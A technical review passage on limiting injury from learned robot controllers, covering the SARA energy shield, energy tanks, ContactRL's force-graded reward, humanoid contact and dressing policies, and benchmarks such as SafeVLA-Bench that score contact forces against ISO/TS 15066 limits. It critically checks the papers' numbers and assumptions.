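The SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues released as a preprint in December 2024, does not need the contact direction. The policy's action sets a goal for the robot. In every control cycle, the shield plans one short step towards that goal, followed by braking to a full stop along the same path. It then calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach while the robot carries out this plan. For the person, it assumes that each body part can move at up to 1.6 m/s, and it adds margins for measurement errors and delays. If the plan passes the safety check, the robot takes the step; otherwise, it brakes according to the last plan that passed. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a way to stop that the shield has already checked.

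An earlier shield by Thumm and Althoff, designed for reinforcement learning, rejected any plan in which contact was possible. SARA allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough for the body part, the tool's shape and the type of contact. For contact with the end of the arm, this is the kinetic energy of the whole arm:

$$T=\tfrac12\,\dot q^{\mathsf T}M(q)\,\dot q$$

Here $\dot q$ contains the joint speeds and $M(q)$ is the robot's inertia matrix. The total energy is at least as large as the energy behind a blow in any single direction, so a limit on the total also limits the energy of a blow in any direction.

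The shield treats a contact as free only if it can rule out clamping, either against a fixed surface such as a table or between two links of the robot. It can do so if:

- the body part cannot reach the second surface
- the gap is wider than the body part
- the robot is moving away from the surface

Two stacked hands could get clamped in a gap that is too wide to clamp one. The shield therefore adds up the widths of body parts that could touch and applies the lowest energy limit among them. Ruling out clamping makes a large difference with sharp tools, and with the edge it lets the robot move more than four times as fast near a hand.

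The guarantee does not cover people who move into the robot. Thumm and colleagues allow for human movement when predicting where contact could occur, but they assume that the closing speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. Suppose someone swings a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg at 1.6 m/s into a stationary arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg. By the ISO energy formula, the hand would absorb about 0.67 J, more than the shield's limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact. Slowing the robot could not prevent this because the arm is already stationary. The shield therefore limits the robot's contribution to a collision rather than the injury itself.

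### Tests of the shield

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot arm. They then simulated a pick-and-place motion in the same space under different safety rules. The table shows how much of its normal motion the robot completed with a blunt tool:

| Safety rule | Motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
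| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop only when contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, adapted from Haddadin and colleagues | 83.4% |
| SARA, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA | 92.6% |

With sharp tools, SARA still completed 92.5%. The gain from distinguishing free from clamped contact is easy to explain for sharp tools, but harder to explain for the blunt tool, because its limits are the same for both kinds of contact. The blunt tool's gain may come from the rule for groups of body parts, which applies only when clamping is possible.

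The people in the recordings could not react to a moving robot, so the team also ran the shield on a real arm with people working beside it. The arm completed 93.7% of its motion, compared with 55.9% under the rule that stops it before any contact.

To test clamped contact, the team drove the arm into a force sensor that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded the limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests checked the robot's control but not the tracking of people.

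The test for free contact is less convincing. The robot struck a pendulum, and the team calculated the energy of the blow from how high the pendulum swung. All the readings were below the limits, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 J. But the pendulum may gain much less energy than the robot had, and it gains only a quarter if the two have equal mass and do not spring apart, so a low reading does not prove that the robot was below the limit. Thumm and colleagues suspected that the contact was less springy than they had assumed, because the readings at higher speeds were far below the limits.

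None of these tests used a learned policy. The energy limit should still apply to one, since the shield checks every motion regardless of its source. The 93% figure may not hold, because a learned policy might move less predictably than a scripted robot or respond badly when the shield slows it down.

### An energy check in a motor factory

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* involves learned controllers, but the energy check was done afterward. The robot maker Neuromeka used a two-armed robot to insert and solder cables on its own production line in Pohang, South Korea. The robot worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. A neural network detected people from laser scans. The robot stopped if someone entered the work area and slowed to 70% speed if someone was just outside it.

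The company then calculated the peak kinetic energy at the reduced speed and compared it with the limits that Thumm and colleagues use for blunt contact. The right arm reached 0.295 J and the left arm 0.167 J. Both were below the limits for the hand, arms and chest, but above the 0.11 J limit for the face.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* relies on the low working height to protect the face. The ends of the arms stay below the head of someone standing upright, and above 0.9 m to protect the legs. Someone leaning over the table should trigger a stop, but their safety then depends on the laser monitor, which the company describes as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system.

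The check also assumes blunt contact, although one of the arms carries a soldering iron. None of these limits account for burns.

In a replay of data from ten motors, the monitor added about 9% to production time. A simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 20 cm of the table added 23%.

### Energy tanks

Another type of filter limits how much energy the motors can supply. An energy tank is a number in the controller that works like a prepaid balance. The designer sets its initial value $e_0$, and after each control step the controller subtracts the work done by the motors:

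$$e_{k+1}=e_k-\tau_k^{\mathsf T}\,(q_{k+1}-q_k)$$

Here $\tau_k$ contains the motor torques during step $k$, and $q_{k+1}-q_k$ is how far the joints moved. When the motors slow the robot down, they do negative work and the balance rises. When the tank is nearly empty, the controller sets the commanded torques to zero. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) combined a tank with a reinforcement-learning agent in simulation, partly to find out how much energy a task needs so that the designer would not have to guess the initial balance. In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues report that the agent learned to do its task within a chosen energy limit, and that such a limit can apply both during and after training.

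Engineers originally used tanks to ensure passivity, which means that a robot cannot keep generating energy without limit when it touches something. Passivity keeps contact stable, but Zanella and colleagues warn against confusing it with safety. A full tank does not restrict the robot, which could release a lot of stored energy in one violent movement. Filling the tank only up to an injury limit would prevent this, but might leave too little energy for the task. Lifting a 1 kg object by 10 cm takes about 1 J, twice the blunt limit for a hand, so the controller would have to account for gravity separately.

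Cutting the torque to zero can itself be dangerous if the robot needs its motors to stay upright. In *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026) say existing energy-limiting methods are complex and act only once the robot has exceeded its limit. Their controller gradually reduces joint stiffness as the robot approaches the limit, while still supporting its weight. If a push makes the robot move too fast, the controller adds damping. They tested it on TALOS, a humanoid robot.

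### Filters compared with training costs

A filter sets a limit that an assessor can measure on the real robot, whichever policy is running. It checks every command, whereas constrained training only limits the average cost. The limit can also change without retraining. For example, the controller can switch to a stricter limit when the robot picks up a sharp tool.

However, the limit holds only if the filter has correct information about the robot and the people around it. Zanella and colleagues note that changing payloads, friction or flexible parts can cause errors in calculations of effective mass. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg picks up a 2 kg part that its model does not include, it will carry about 50% more energy than the filter calculates.

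Tracking people is harder still. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-capture system, although they say their method could also work with laser scanners or depth cameras. Without tracking, the Franka arm would have to keep to its speed limit for a clamped face, which in the review's calculations is about 6% of the safe speed near an unclamped chest. This would make many tasks impractically slow.

Filters that only adjust speed also don't make the policy gentler. The policy may keep swinging a heavy tool past someone's head, slowed by the filter each time, without learning to take another route, turn the sharp end away or choose a posture with a lower effective mass. Below the limit, the filter treats a blow of 0.48 J and a touch of 0.05 J the same. If the tracking fails to detect a person, nothing in the policy makes a collision less severe.

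Humanoids pose a further problem because SARA assumes that a stopped robot is safe. A fixed arm can stop almost anywhere, but a walking robot that stops mid-step may fall on someone. Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work.

These weaknesses are a reason to combine the two methods. Training with a graded cost could make hard collisions rare, and the filter could limit the energy of those that remain. The policy should train with the filter on so that it learns to adapt when the filter slows the robot. But the filter would then prevent most of the severe collisions that the policy could learn from. One solution would be to base the cost on the motion the policy requested, before the filter changed it, so that the policy would still be penalized for requesting hard blows that the filter prevented.

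For a factory arm with a known tool and reliable tracking, the filter should be the main protection, since no penalty used in training provides a comparable limit. Training matters more for a robot in a home, where people are harder to track and the robot handles many different objects. ContactRL, a reinforcement-learning system with a contact-force limit in its reward, also uses a filter.

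## ContactRL: a contact-force limit as a training reward

A robot can hardly pick a screw from someone's open palm without touching the hand. Penalizing every contact would discourage it from trying, so in *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the reward depend on contact force. They trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper, in simulation. With an energy-limiting filter switched on, the real arm then took objects from people's hands.

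### How the reward treats force

At each step the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand, along with the gripper's velocity, and outputs a small movement. These inputs include no force reading, so the policy can learn to arrive gently but cannot ease off when it touches the hand. The force $F$ on the hand, in newtons, affects training through the safety term of the reward:

$$r_s=\begin{cases}0 & \text{no contact}\\ 50-F & \text{contact with } F\le 50\\ -(F-50) & \text{contact with } F>50\end{cases}$$

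A touch of 10 N earns 40 points, staying away earns nothing, and a blow of 70 N loses 20. The term rewards gentle contact as well as penalizing hard contact. The rewards for contact below and above the limit lie on the same straight line, so each extra newton lowers the reward by one point, whether the force is 10 N or 100 N. Raising the limit to 140 N would add 90 points to every contact but leave the difference between a soft and a hard one unchanged, so in training the limit only sets the size of the bonus for touching.

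The full reward doubles this term and adds 500 points when the gripper reaches the object. Other terms encourage the robot to approach quickly, move smoothly and take smaller steps near the hand. Without those other terms, a contact at force $F$ earns about $600-2F$ points, so hitting the palm at 100 N, twice the limit, still earns 400. Avoiding the hand would be the better choice only if the force exceeded 300 N, so the robot's only reason to be gentle is that a softer touch earns more points.

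Slowing down also reduces the final reward, because the discount factor of 0.99 takes off about 1%, or roughly 6 points, for each step of delay. An extra step is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the force by at least about 3 N.

### Where the 50 N limit comes from

Mulkana and colleagues treat contact forces above 50 N as uncomfortable, citing two papers, neither of which studies pain in the palm. *Modeling contact forces during human-robot interactions for performing activities of daily living* (Bilyea, French and Abdullah, 2023) measures the forces between people and robotic tools for personal care, which peaked at 55.66 N for hair brushing, 36.40 N for face wiping and 11.11 N for shaving. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) models the force on a trapped body part while the robot detects the collision and brakes.

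The figure is strict by ISO standards, at about a third of the 140 N limit for pressing on a hand and less than a fifth of the 280 N limit for brief contact. It is less cautious for small objects. In Fraunhofer's pressing tests with a 14 mm block, hand pain began at roughly 50 N on average, and the tip of a screw, which is much smaller, could hurt at a lower force. Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that comfort also depends on contact area, duration and impulse, but the reward includes none of them.

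### Results in simulation

The team trained the policy in PyBullet, a physics simulator, at 60 steps per second, which is coarse for simulating an impact. A flat 0.5 kg plate stood in for the hand, and the object on it weighed 2 g. The plate's position changed between episodes. The plate has no fingers or soft tissue, so the simulated forces are at best a rough guide to those on a real palm.

When the reward covered only reaching the object, the robot's contact force exceeded 50 N in 52% of test episodes. Adding the safety term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13% without slowing the robot. Only the safety term differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that a graded force term can change a policy's behavior.

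The final version exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes, with a median peak force below 10 N. It also doubled the weight of the safety term and added the terms for smooth motion and smaller steps. Doubling the weight alone had made the robot overly cautious, and with the smoothness term it still approached too abruptly. Much of the further improvement may therefore have come from the term for step size, which doesn't measure force. (As printed, the formula rewards jerky motion, presumably because a minus sign is missing.)

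Mulkana and colleagues also compared ContactRL with two constrained methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty weight during training:

| Method | Success rate | Mean time | Mean force ± standard deviation | Violations in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 0.50 s | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 1 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 0.35 s | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 7 |
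| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 1.08 s | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 1 |

The paper reports violation rates of 0.20% for both ContactRL and SAC-Lagrangian and 2.41% for CPO. These rates do not match the counts, since one violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1% and seven are 0.7%. By either measure, ContactRL was no safer than SAC-Lagrangian, but it completed the task far more often. CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations. The large standard deviation of its force suggests a few very hard blows.

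A policy can satisfy any force limit by never touching the hand, which may be why the constrained methods succeeded less often. ContactRL discourages this by giving a bonus for gentle contact. But the paper does not state which costs and budgets the other two methods used, so the results do not show that a fixed reward is better than constrained training in general.

### The energy cap and the real handovers

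In simulation, random variation in the policy's actions still caused sudden movements late in the approach, so the team added a filter for the real robot. The filter smooths the commanded motion and reduces the speed whenever the kinetic energy at the end of the arm would exceed 0.30 J. At the team's assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this limits the speed to about 0.80 m/s.

Mulkana and colleagues say this cap keeps the contact force below 50 N, but in the ISO model, with its stiffness for the hand, a 0.93 kg mass moving at 0.80 m/s would produce about 130 N on a free hand and 210 N on a clamped one. Palm tissue may be softer than the ISO value, but a clamped palm would have to be about 18 times softer to keep the force at 50 N. The cap also does not limit how hard the motors can push after a slow first contact.

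The assumed mass also looks too low. The Franka arm, without a payload, had an effective mass of 2.9 kg in the posture that Kirschner and colleagues tested. If the UR3e and its gripper had an effective mass of 3 kg, they would have almost 1 J of kinetic energy at the permitted speed. The 0.30 J cap is reasonable, since it is below the 0.49 J that Thumm and colleagues allow for blunt contact with a hand, but it does not guarantee that contact forces stay within the limit used in training.

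In the real tests, the arm took five kinds of object from twelve volunteers, with two object positions and three attempts for each combination. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured less than 10 N in all 360 handovers and less than 7 N in 95% of them. Most peaks were below 3 N. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest median forces, and the cube the lowest.

The team compared objects and positions using an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether averages differ between conditions. With $n$ volunteers, the error terms should have $4(n-1)$ degrees of freedom for the five objects and $n-1$ for the two positions. The paper reports 28 and 7, which both correspond to eight volunteers, four fewer than took part. It does not explain the difference. If the analysis left out four people, it covered only 240 handovers.

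The forces were low, but they do not show how much the trained reward contributed, because every handover used both the policy and the energy cap. The team did not test the policy without the cap, or the cap with a policy trained only to reach the object. The volunteers may also have helped keep the forces low. The team had told them to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. The arm missed its target by more than 1 cm in half of 30 separate reaching tests. Mulkana and colleagues say the hand movements did not affect the force measurements.

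### Humanoids that hug and shake hands

Two other teams trained humanoids for deliberate contact. For *GentleHumanoid* (2025), Lu, Feng and colleagues trained a robot to yield when someone pushes or pulls its arms. In simulation, virtual springs applied the forces a person might exert. The policy received a force limit between 5 and 15 N as an input, so a user could set it low for a hug and higher for helping someone stand up. The reward included a fixed penalty whenever the force exceeded the limit by more than 10 N.

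Lu and colleagues checked this range against ISO/TS 15066 and studies of comfort. A force of 15 N on 0.25 cm² gives a pressure of 60 N/cm², half the ISO limit for the chest. Over 16 cm², a more realistic contact area for a hug, the range gives about 3 to 9 kPa. An earlier study measured less than 7 kPa in children's soft hugs and about 18 kPa in strong ones.

On a real humanoid, moving the arm took a peak force of 24.6 N with an ordinary motion-tracking policy and 51.1 N with one trained to withstand strong forces. With its force limit set to 10 N, *GentleHumanoid* needed about that much, although the actual forces sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N. Its training also rewarded the robot for moving like a soft spring, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty either.

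*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid to hug, shake hands, link arms, pat backs and give high-fives. The simulated partner is a physical body that pushes back on contact. The reward's force term gives contacts that belong to the gesture the full reward between 5 and 50 N and less outside that range. It penalizes other contacts above 5 N in proportion to their force.

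In ContactRL, the force term for an intended contact never becomes negative. A separate term with ten times the weight rewards the robot for touching the right place, and above 1 N it does not depend on force. A robot that made an intended contact at 200 N would therefore lose the force reward but could keep the much larger reward for touching. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 31 of 50 trials, but the team counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the gesture or came close enough, regardless of how hard it pressed.

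### Dressing and bathing

In dressing, the robot applies much of its force through the garment, which simulators model poorly. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a dressing policy in simulation and a separate force-prediction model on real data. The robot uses the predictions to avoid actions that would press too hard. This limits force when the robot acts but does not train the policy to apply less force.

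Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, instead used measured force to retrain the policy. They recorded 192 dressing trials on eight people who moved their arms, then fine-tuned the policy with this penalty:

$$r_{\text{force}}=-\min\!\left(1,\frac{F}{8}\right)^{2}$$

The 8 N in the formula is the 95th percentile of the forces in the recordings, not a pain or injury limit. The penalty rises steeply up to 8 N and then stays flat, so contacts of 9 N and 17 N receive the same penalty. A separate rule stopped evaluation trials when the force exceeded 18 N.

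The table compares the force terms of the four trained systems. The values exclude the weights in each reward, so only the pattern within a row is meaningful:

| Force term | 5 N | 10 N | 50 N | 100 N | 200 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | 45 | 40 | 0 | −50 | −150 |
| Lu and colleagues, limit set to 10 N | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shibata and colleagues, intended contact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
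| Shibata and colleagues, other contact | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Hao and colleagues | −0.39 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only ContactRL's term and the one for unintended contact still take clearly different values for hard blows of different force. The flat penalties suit gentle tasks in which something else stops the robot at high force, but they would not train a policy to cause a bruise rather than a fracture.

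Hao and colleagues tested the new policy on twelve people. It pulled the sleeve over 85% of the arm on average, and participants rated its force as more appropriate than that of two earlier policies, including the one by Sun and colleagues. The new policy could also sense force and had learned from moving arms, so the penalty's own effect on the ratings is unclear. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) considers the policy's real-time adaptation to movement still limited and trains on human demonstrations instead. *Wearing A Coat* (2026) puts a force cost directly into the robot's controller, using a simulation of the clothing, and reports lower peak forces.

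*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) tests bathing policies on a simulated person whose body deforms and whose joints move under contact. It measures contact force because a robot can reach the right body part while pressing too hard. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026) recorded the forces that trained clinicians applied while bathing people, then used the recordings to control a soft robotic hand on a mannequin. Such recordings could supply a target force for intended contact. An injury limit gives only the maximum, and a robot washing someone's back also has to press hard enough to clean it.

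## SafeVLA-Bench: ISO force limits in scoring vision-language-action models

ContactRL and the dressing and hugging systems learned from contact force during training, whereas vision-language-action models usually learn by copying demonstrations. Most benchmarks for these models check only whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that slams a bottle into a shelf passes if the bottle ends up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescores such tasks for safety, using a force limit based on ISO/TS 15066. Its score is graded and includes a number from injury research, but none of the scenes include a person.

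### Scoring a run after it has finished

The benchmark adds no tasks of its own. The team ran existing models on two sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which a Franka arm handles objects on a table, and RoboCasa-365, which is set in kitchens. At every control step, a recorder saved the positions of the objects, the contact forces and the torques in the robot's joints. A separate program then checked each recording against up to eight kinds of safety condition:

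| Condition | Limit | Severe mark |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the arm on furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Force of a held object on furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Force of any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object the task does not involve | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° | 30° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
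| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed | any contact |

Because the recorder does not affect the robot, the success rates remain comparable with earlier results on the same tasks. The method also takes little compute. Checking 600 stored episodes against an additional condition took 1.3 seconds on one processor core.

Each task has tags that switch off unsuitable conditions, leaving between three and seven active. For example, sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it about 60°, so the tilt condition would otherwise classify every success as unsafe.

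An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks any remaining condition at any moment. For contact force, the program calculates the smallest margin during the episode,

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(200-F(t)\big)$$

where $F(t)$ is the largest contact force at step $t$, in newtons. A negative margin means that the robot broke the limit.

### The severity index

To grade the violations, Fan and colleagues added a Violation Severity Index. For contact force, it rises in a straight line from 0 at the limit to 1 at the severe mark:

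$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,F_{\text{peak}}-200)}{400-200}\right)$$

A peak of 201 N gives 0.005 and a peak of 300 N gives 0.5. A peak of 500 N would give 1.5, which the formula clips to 1. Each episode receives the highest value among its conditions, and a model's index is the average over all its episodes.

The severity index can rank models differently from the share of unsafe episodes. In an earlier version of the paper, which set the severe mark for force at 500 N, the model π0 had fewer unsafe kitchen episodes than GR00T-N1.5 (55% against 59%), but its violations scored as more severe (an index of 0.197 against 0.173).

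However, the score changes with force only between 200 and 400 N. A touch of 5 N and a push of 199 N both score 0, while 400 N and 4,000 N both score 1. The index also combines very different events, so a high value does not necessarily mean a dangerous collision. Pushing a plate 10 mm across the table scores as much as striking something at 400 N, and so does any contact between two parts of the arm.

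The 400 N mark uses the factor of two by which ISO/TS 15066 raises most force limits for brief contact. Fan and colleagues call this a heuristic, and the standard does not use the factor to mark severe harm. The earlier version attributed its 500 N mark to the standard's limit for pressing on the back of the hand, but that limit is 140 N, so the revised explanation is more accurate.

### How often successful robots broke the limits

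SafeVLA-Bench tested 18 models on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, in a total of 22,500 episodes. Fifteen of the LIBERO models had success rates above 90%, but 18 to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56% of each model's successful episodes broke at least one condition.

Contact force accounts for only some of the violations in successful episodes. In the LIBERO suite that tests spatial instructions, 76 to 100% of them came from nudging an object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm. Force accounted for more, 46 to 82%, in the suite with varied goals, such as opening a drawer. In the kitchens, the three force conditions made up 48 to 70% of violations, and tilting a held object made up most of the rest. The kitchen figure overstates the role of force, because an arm that hits a cupboard with more than 200 N breaks two of the force conditions.

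Many of the force violations were very short. When the team counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for at least two consecutive control steps, the share of unsafe episodes among the fifteen LIBERO models fell to 10–22%, and the share of unsafe successes in the kitchens fell to 26–46%. A control step lasts 0.05 seconds in the paper's sample recording, so the excluded peaks were far shorter than the standard's half-second limit for transient contact. They may have been real impacts, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator represents brief impacts poorly.

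The earlier version of the paper also tested other force limits, using five models on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. All other conditions stayed the same:

| Force limit | Safe episodes, LIBERO | Safe episodes, RoboCasa-365 | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 76.4% | 12.1% | 86.5% |
| 200 N | 86.5% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| 500 N | 89.9% | 78.2% | 24.3% |

The kitchen results depend heavily on the force limit. With the ISO limit for pressing on a hand, 140 N, they would fall between the first two rows. Even with the limits on force, object movement, tilt and torque all relaxed together, 7.9% of all kitchen episodes and 0.9% of all LIBERO episodes were successful but unsafe. The finding that successful episodes can involve rough handling is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

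### Training on the safety labels

Fan and colleagues also used the benchmark to retrain one model, π0.5, on the spatial LIBERO tasks. They ran the model 1,600 times, eight times from each starting position. It completed the task in 1,577 runs, of which 202 were unsafe. The team then formed 607 pairs, each matching a safe success with an unsafe one from the same starting position.

The training method was direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one example in each pair over the other. Let $L_\theta(e)$ be the model's average error when it predicts the actions in episode $e$, and $L_{\text{ref}}(e)$ the error of a frozen copy of the original model. For a safe episode $e^+$ and an unsafe episode $e^-$, training minimizes

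$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\big[(L_\theta(e^+)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^+))-(L_\theta(e^-)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^-))\big]\big\}\Big)+\lambda L_\theta(e^+)$$

The first term falls when the model gets better at predicting the safe actions relative to the unsafe ones. The second term rewards the model for imitating the safe episode. $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights.

The original model was safe in 85.0% of 200 test episodes. Three training runs with different random seeds produced models that were safe in 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, an average of 90.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 99.5% for the original to an average of 98.7% for the new models. The least safe of the three had only seven fewer unsafe episodes than the original. The test used new starting positions but the same ten tasks, so it does not show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

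This experiment used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The formula does not include the severity index, so an unsafe run counted the same whether it broke a limit slightly or badly. Almost all the violations in the training runs came from moving an uninvolved object, so the result provides very little evidence about reducing contact force.

Another method did use the severity index, to label runs for training. The team gave each run one point for a safe success, subtracted its severity index, and labeled the run "good" or "bad" by comparing this score with the average for its starting position. The model trained on these labels was safe in 84.0% of episodes, and its severity index rose from 0.107 to 0.151. This poor result is weak evidence against graded costs because the method reduced each score to one of two labels before training.

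A third method ranked safe successes by their margins and trained on the best ones. It reached 86.5%, compared with 86.0% for safe successes chosen at random, a difference of one episode in 200.

### A limit for human tissue applied to furniture

Fan and colleagues base the 200 N limit on the ISO body-region limits in general, without choosing a particular region. It would be lenient for much of the body, since it is about three times the ISO limit for the face (65 N) and higher than the limits for pressing on a hand (140 N) or forearm (160 N). In the Fraunhofer tests, blows to the back of the hand with a small block began to hurt at an average of 88 N, a force that would score 0 on the severity index.

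The larger problem is that the robot hits wood and metal, which are much stiffer than flesh. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg moves at 0.25 m/s and hits a kitchen cupboard with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, about 13 times the ISO value for a hand. In the ISO two-mass model, the peak force would be about 430 N, enough for the maximum severity score. The same motion would produce about 50 N on a free hand and 120 N on a clamped one, both within the ISO limits. The cupboard's stiffness is assumed, but the calculation shows how a force measured on furniture can greatly overstate the danger to a person.

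The benchmark also misses motions that would be dangerous if someone were nearby. A robot arm swinging through empty space at 2 m/s produces no contact force to record. The program reports when the gripper exceeds 1 m/s, but speed does not affect the safety score. Fan and colleagues exclude it because the recordings lack the information needed to convert speed into risk, including how close people are, what the robot is carrying and how quickly it can stop. This reason is sensible, but speed matters most in a free impact, and the score omits it.

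SafeVLA-Bench defends the limit as an external reference point that others can inspect and adjust, and says that it does not certify a robot as safe. The team set the limit before testing the models, so they could not choose a value to suit the results. This is a good defence of using the benchmark to compare how roughly models treat a kitchen. That comparison needs a shared limit, and anyone who prefers another value can recalculate the scores from the recordings.

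Fan and colleagues tried adding a limit on twisting loads at the point of contact, based on the torque limit of the robot's joints. They left it out of the score because a limit for joints does not transfer to contacts elsewhere on the robot. The same objection applies to using a limit for human tissue on a cupboard, which weakens the case for using an injury standard. A limit based on the strength of cupboards and crockery would suit the benchmark's scenes better, and SafeVLA-Bench already includes an optional 50 N limit for fragile held objects.

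A model that hits cupboards may also be more likely to hit people hard, but none of these tests could show this. The team's small trial on a real arm could not show it either, because the arm had no calibrated force sensing. The team judged from video only whether the arm disturbed other objects or let its target slip. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe by those criteria.

### Two benchmarks that also measure force

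Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, grade contact force differently. Their safety score $q$ is the allowed force minus the measured force. Costs begin in a warning band of width $\epsilon$ below the limit:

$$c=g\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon-q)\big)$$

The function $g$ gives a higher cost the further the robot goes into the band. With a limit of 100 N and a band 20 N wide, for example, a force of 90 N would already have a cost. The benchmark adds up the costs over the episode, so sustained pressing has a higher total cost than a single knock of the same force. In the scenarios focused on force, the model OpenVLA-oft completed 46% of episodes safely, with an average normalized cost of 0.17, and the weaker ACT completed 22% safely, with a cost of 0.40.

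The shape of this cost function makes it more useful than the severity index for penalizing prolonged contact, but it has no connection to injury data. Lyu and colleagues do not give the force limits in newtons, and they leave human-robot interaction to future work.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does include human bodies in its scenes. In one set of tasks, the robot works with a simulated person, and in another it must avoid realistic hands holding objects. The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded 83 to 89% of the time on the first set, depending on the difficulty level, but only 51 to 59% on the second. At the hardest level of hand avoidance, it collided in 10% of trials, so most of its failures there did not involve a collision.

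Any forbidden contact, however gentle, ends the trial as a failure. A separate rule ends the trial if the gripper's force on a chosen object, such as a hand in the paper's example, exceeds a threshold. Cui and colleagues do not state the threshold or link it to tissue limits.

Therefore, none of the three benchmarks measures harm to a body. LIBERO-Safety comes closest because it can already measure the force on a simulated hand. Comparing that force with a limit for real hands would be a small change to the scoring, but the result would be meaningful only if the simulated hand responded to a blow roughly as a real one does.

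## What a simulator must model

A physics simulator computes a contact force for every collision, but that force may be very different from what a real hand or head would experience. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* cites a 2012 report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive on what determines how hard a robot hits someone. The factors include the relative speed, the shape and hardness of the contacting part, the robot's mass, and how quickly the robot detects the collision and brakes. A simulator must model these factors and the mechanics of the human body accurately, with time steps short enough to capture an impact.

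### An impact that fits inside one time step

A blow at the top speed that ContactRL's 0.30 J energy cap allows shows why the time step matters. Suppose the end of the arm, with its assumed mass of 0.93 kg, hits a free hand at 0.80 m/s. The hand weighs 0.5 kg, as in ContactRL's simulator, and has the ISO stiffness of 75 N/mm. In the two-mass model, contact lasts for half an oscillation of the spring between the masses:

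$$\mu=\frac{0.93\times0.5}{0.93+0.5}\approx0.325\ \text{kg}$$

$$T=\pi\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{k}}=\pi\sqrt{\frac{0.325}{75{,}000}}\approx6.5\ \text{ms},\qquad F_{\text{peak}}=v\sqrt{k\mu}=0.80\sqrt{75{,}000\times0.325}\approx125\ \text{N}$$

Under this model, the cap alone does not keep the force below the 50 N limit that Mulkana and colleagues used in training. The cap limits the momentum, but the hand's stiffness affects how quickly the momentum changes. Staying below 50 N would require a hand about six times softer or a cap of about 0.05 J.

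The simulator used for training ran at 60 steps per second, so each step lasted 16.7 ms. The whole impact fits inside a single step. An engine that treats both bodies as rigid would calculate the impulse needed to stop them moving towards each other, here about 0.26 N·s, and divide it by the length of the step to get a force:

| Steps per second | Step length | Calculated force |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7 ms | 16 N |
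| 240 | 4.2 ms | 62 N |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 260 N |

The same blow would pass a 50 N limit at 60 steps per second and fail it at 240. None of these forces matches the 125 N peak, although the impulse is the same in every row. At 60 steps per second, the arm could strike at about 2.6 m/s before the calculated force reached 50 N. The two-mass model gives a peak of about 400 N at that speed. These are not ContactRL's readings, which also depended on the simulated motors and how the engine corrected overlaps. A policy trained on such averages could still learn that slower contact is better, but the limit in newtons would not correspond to a real force.

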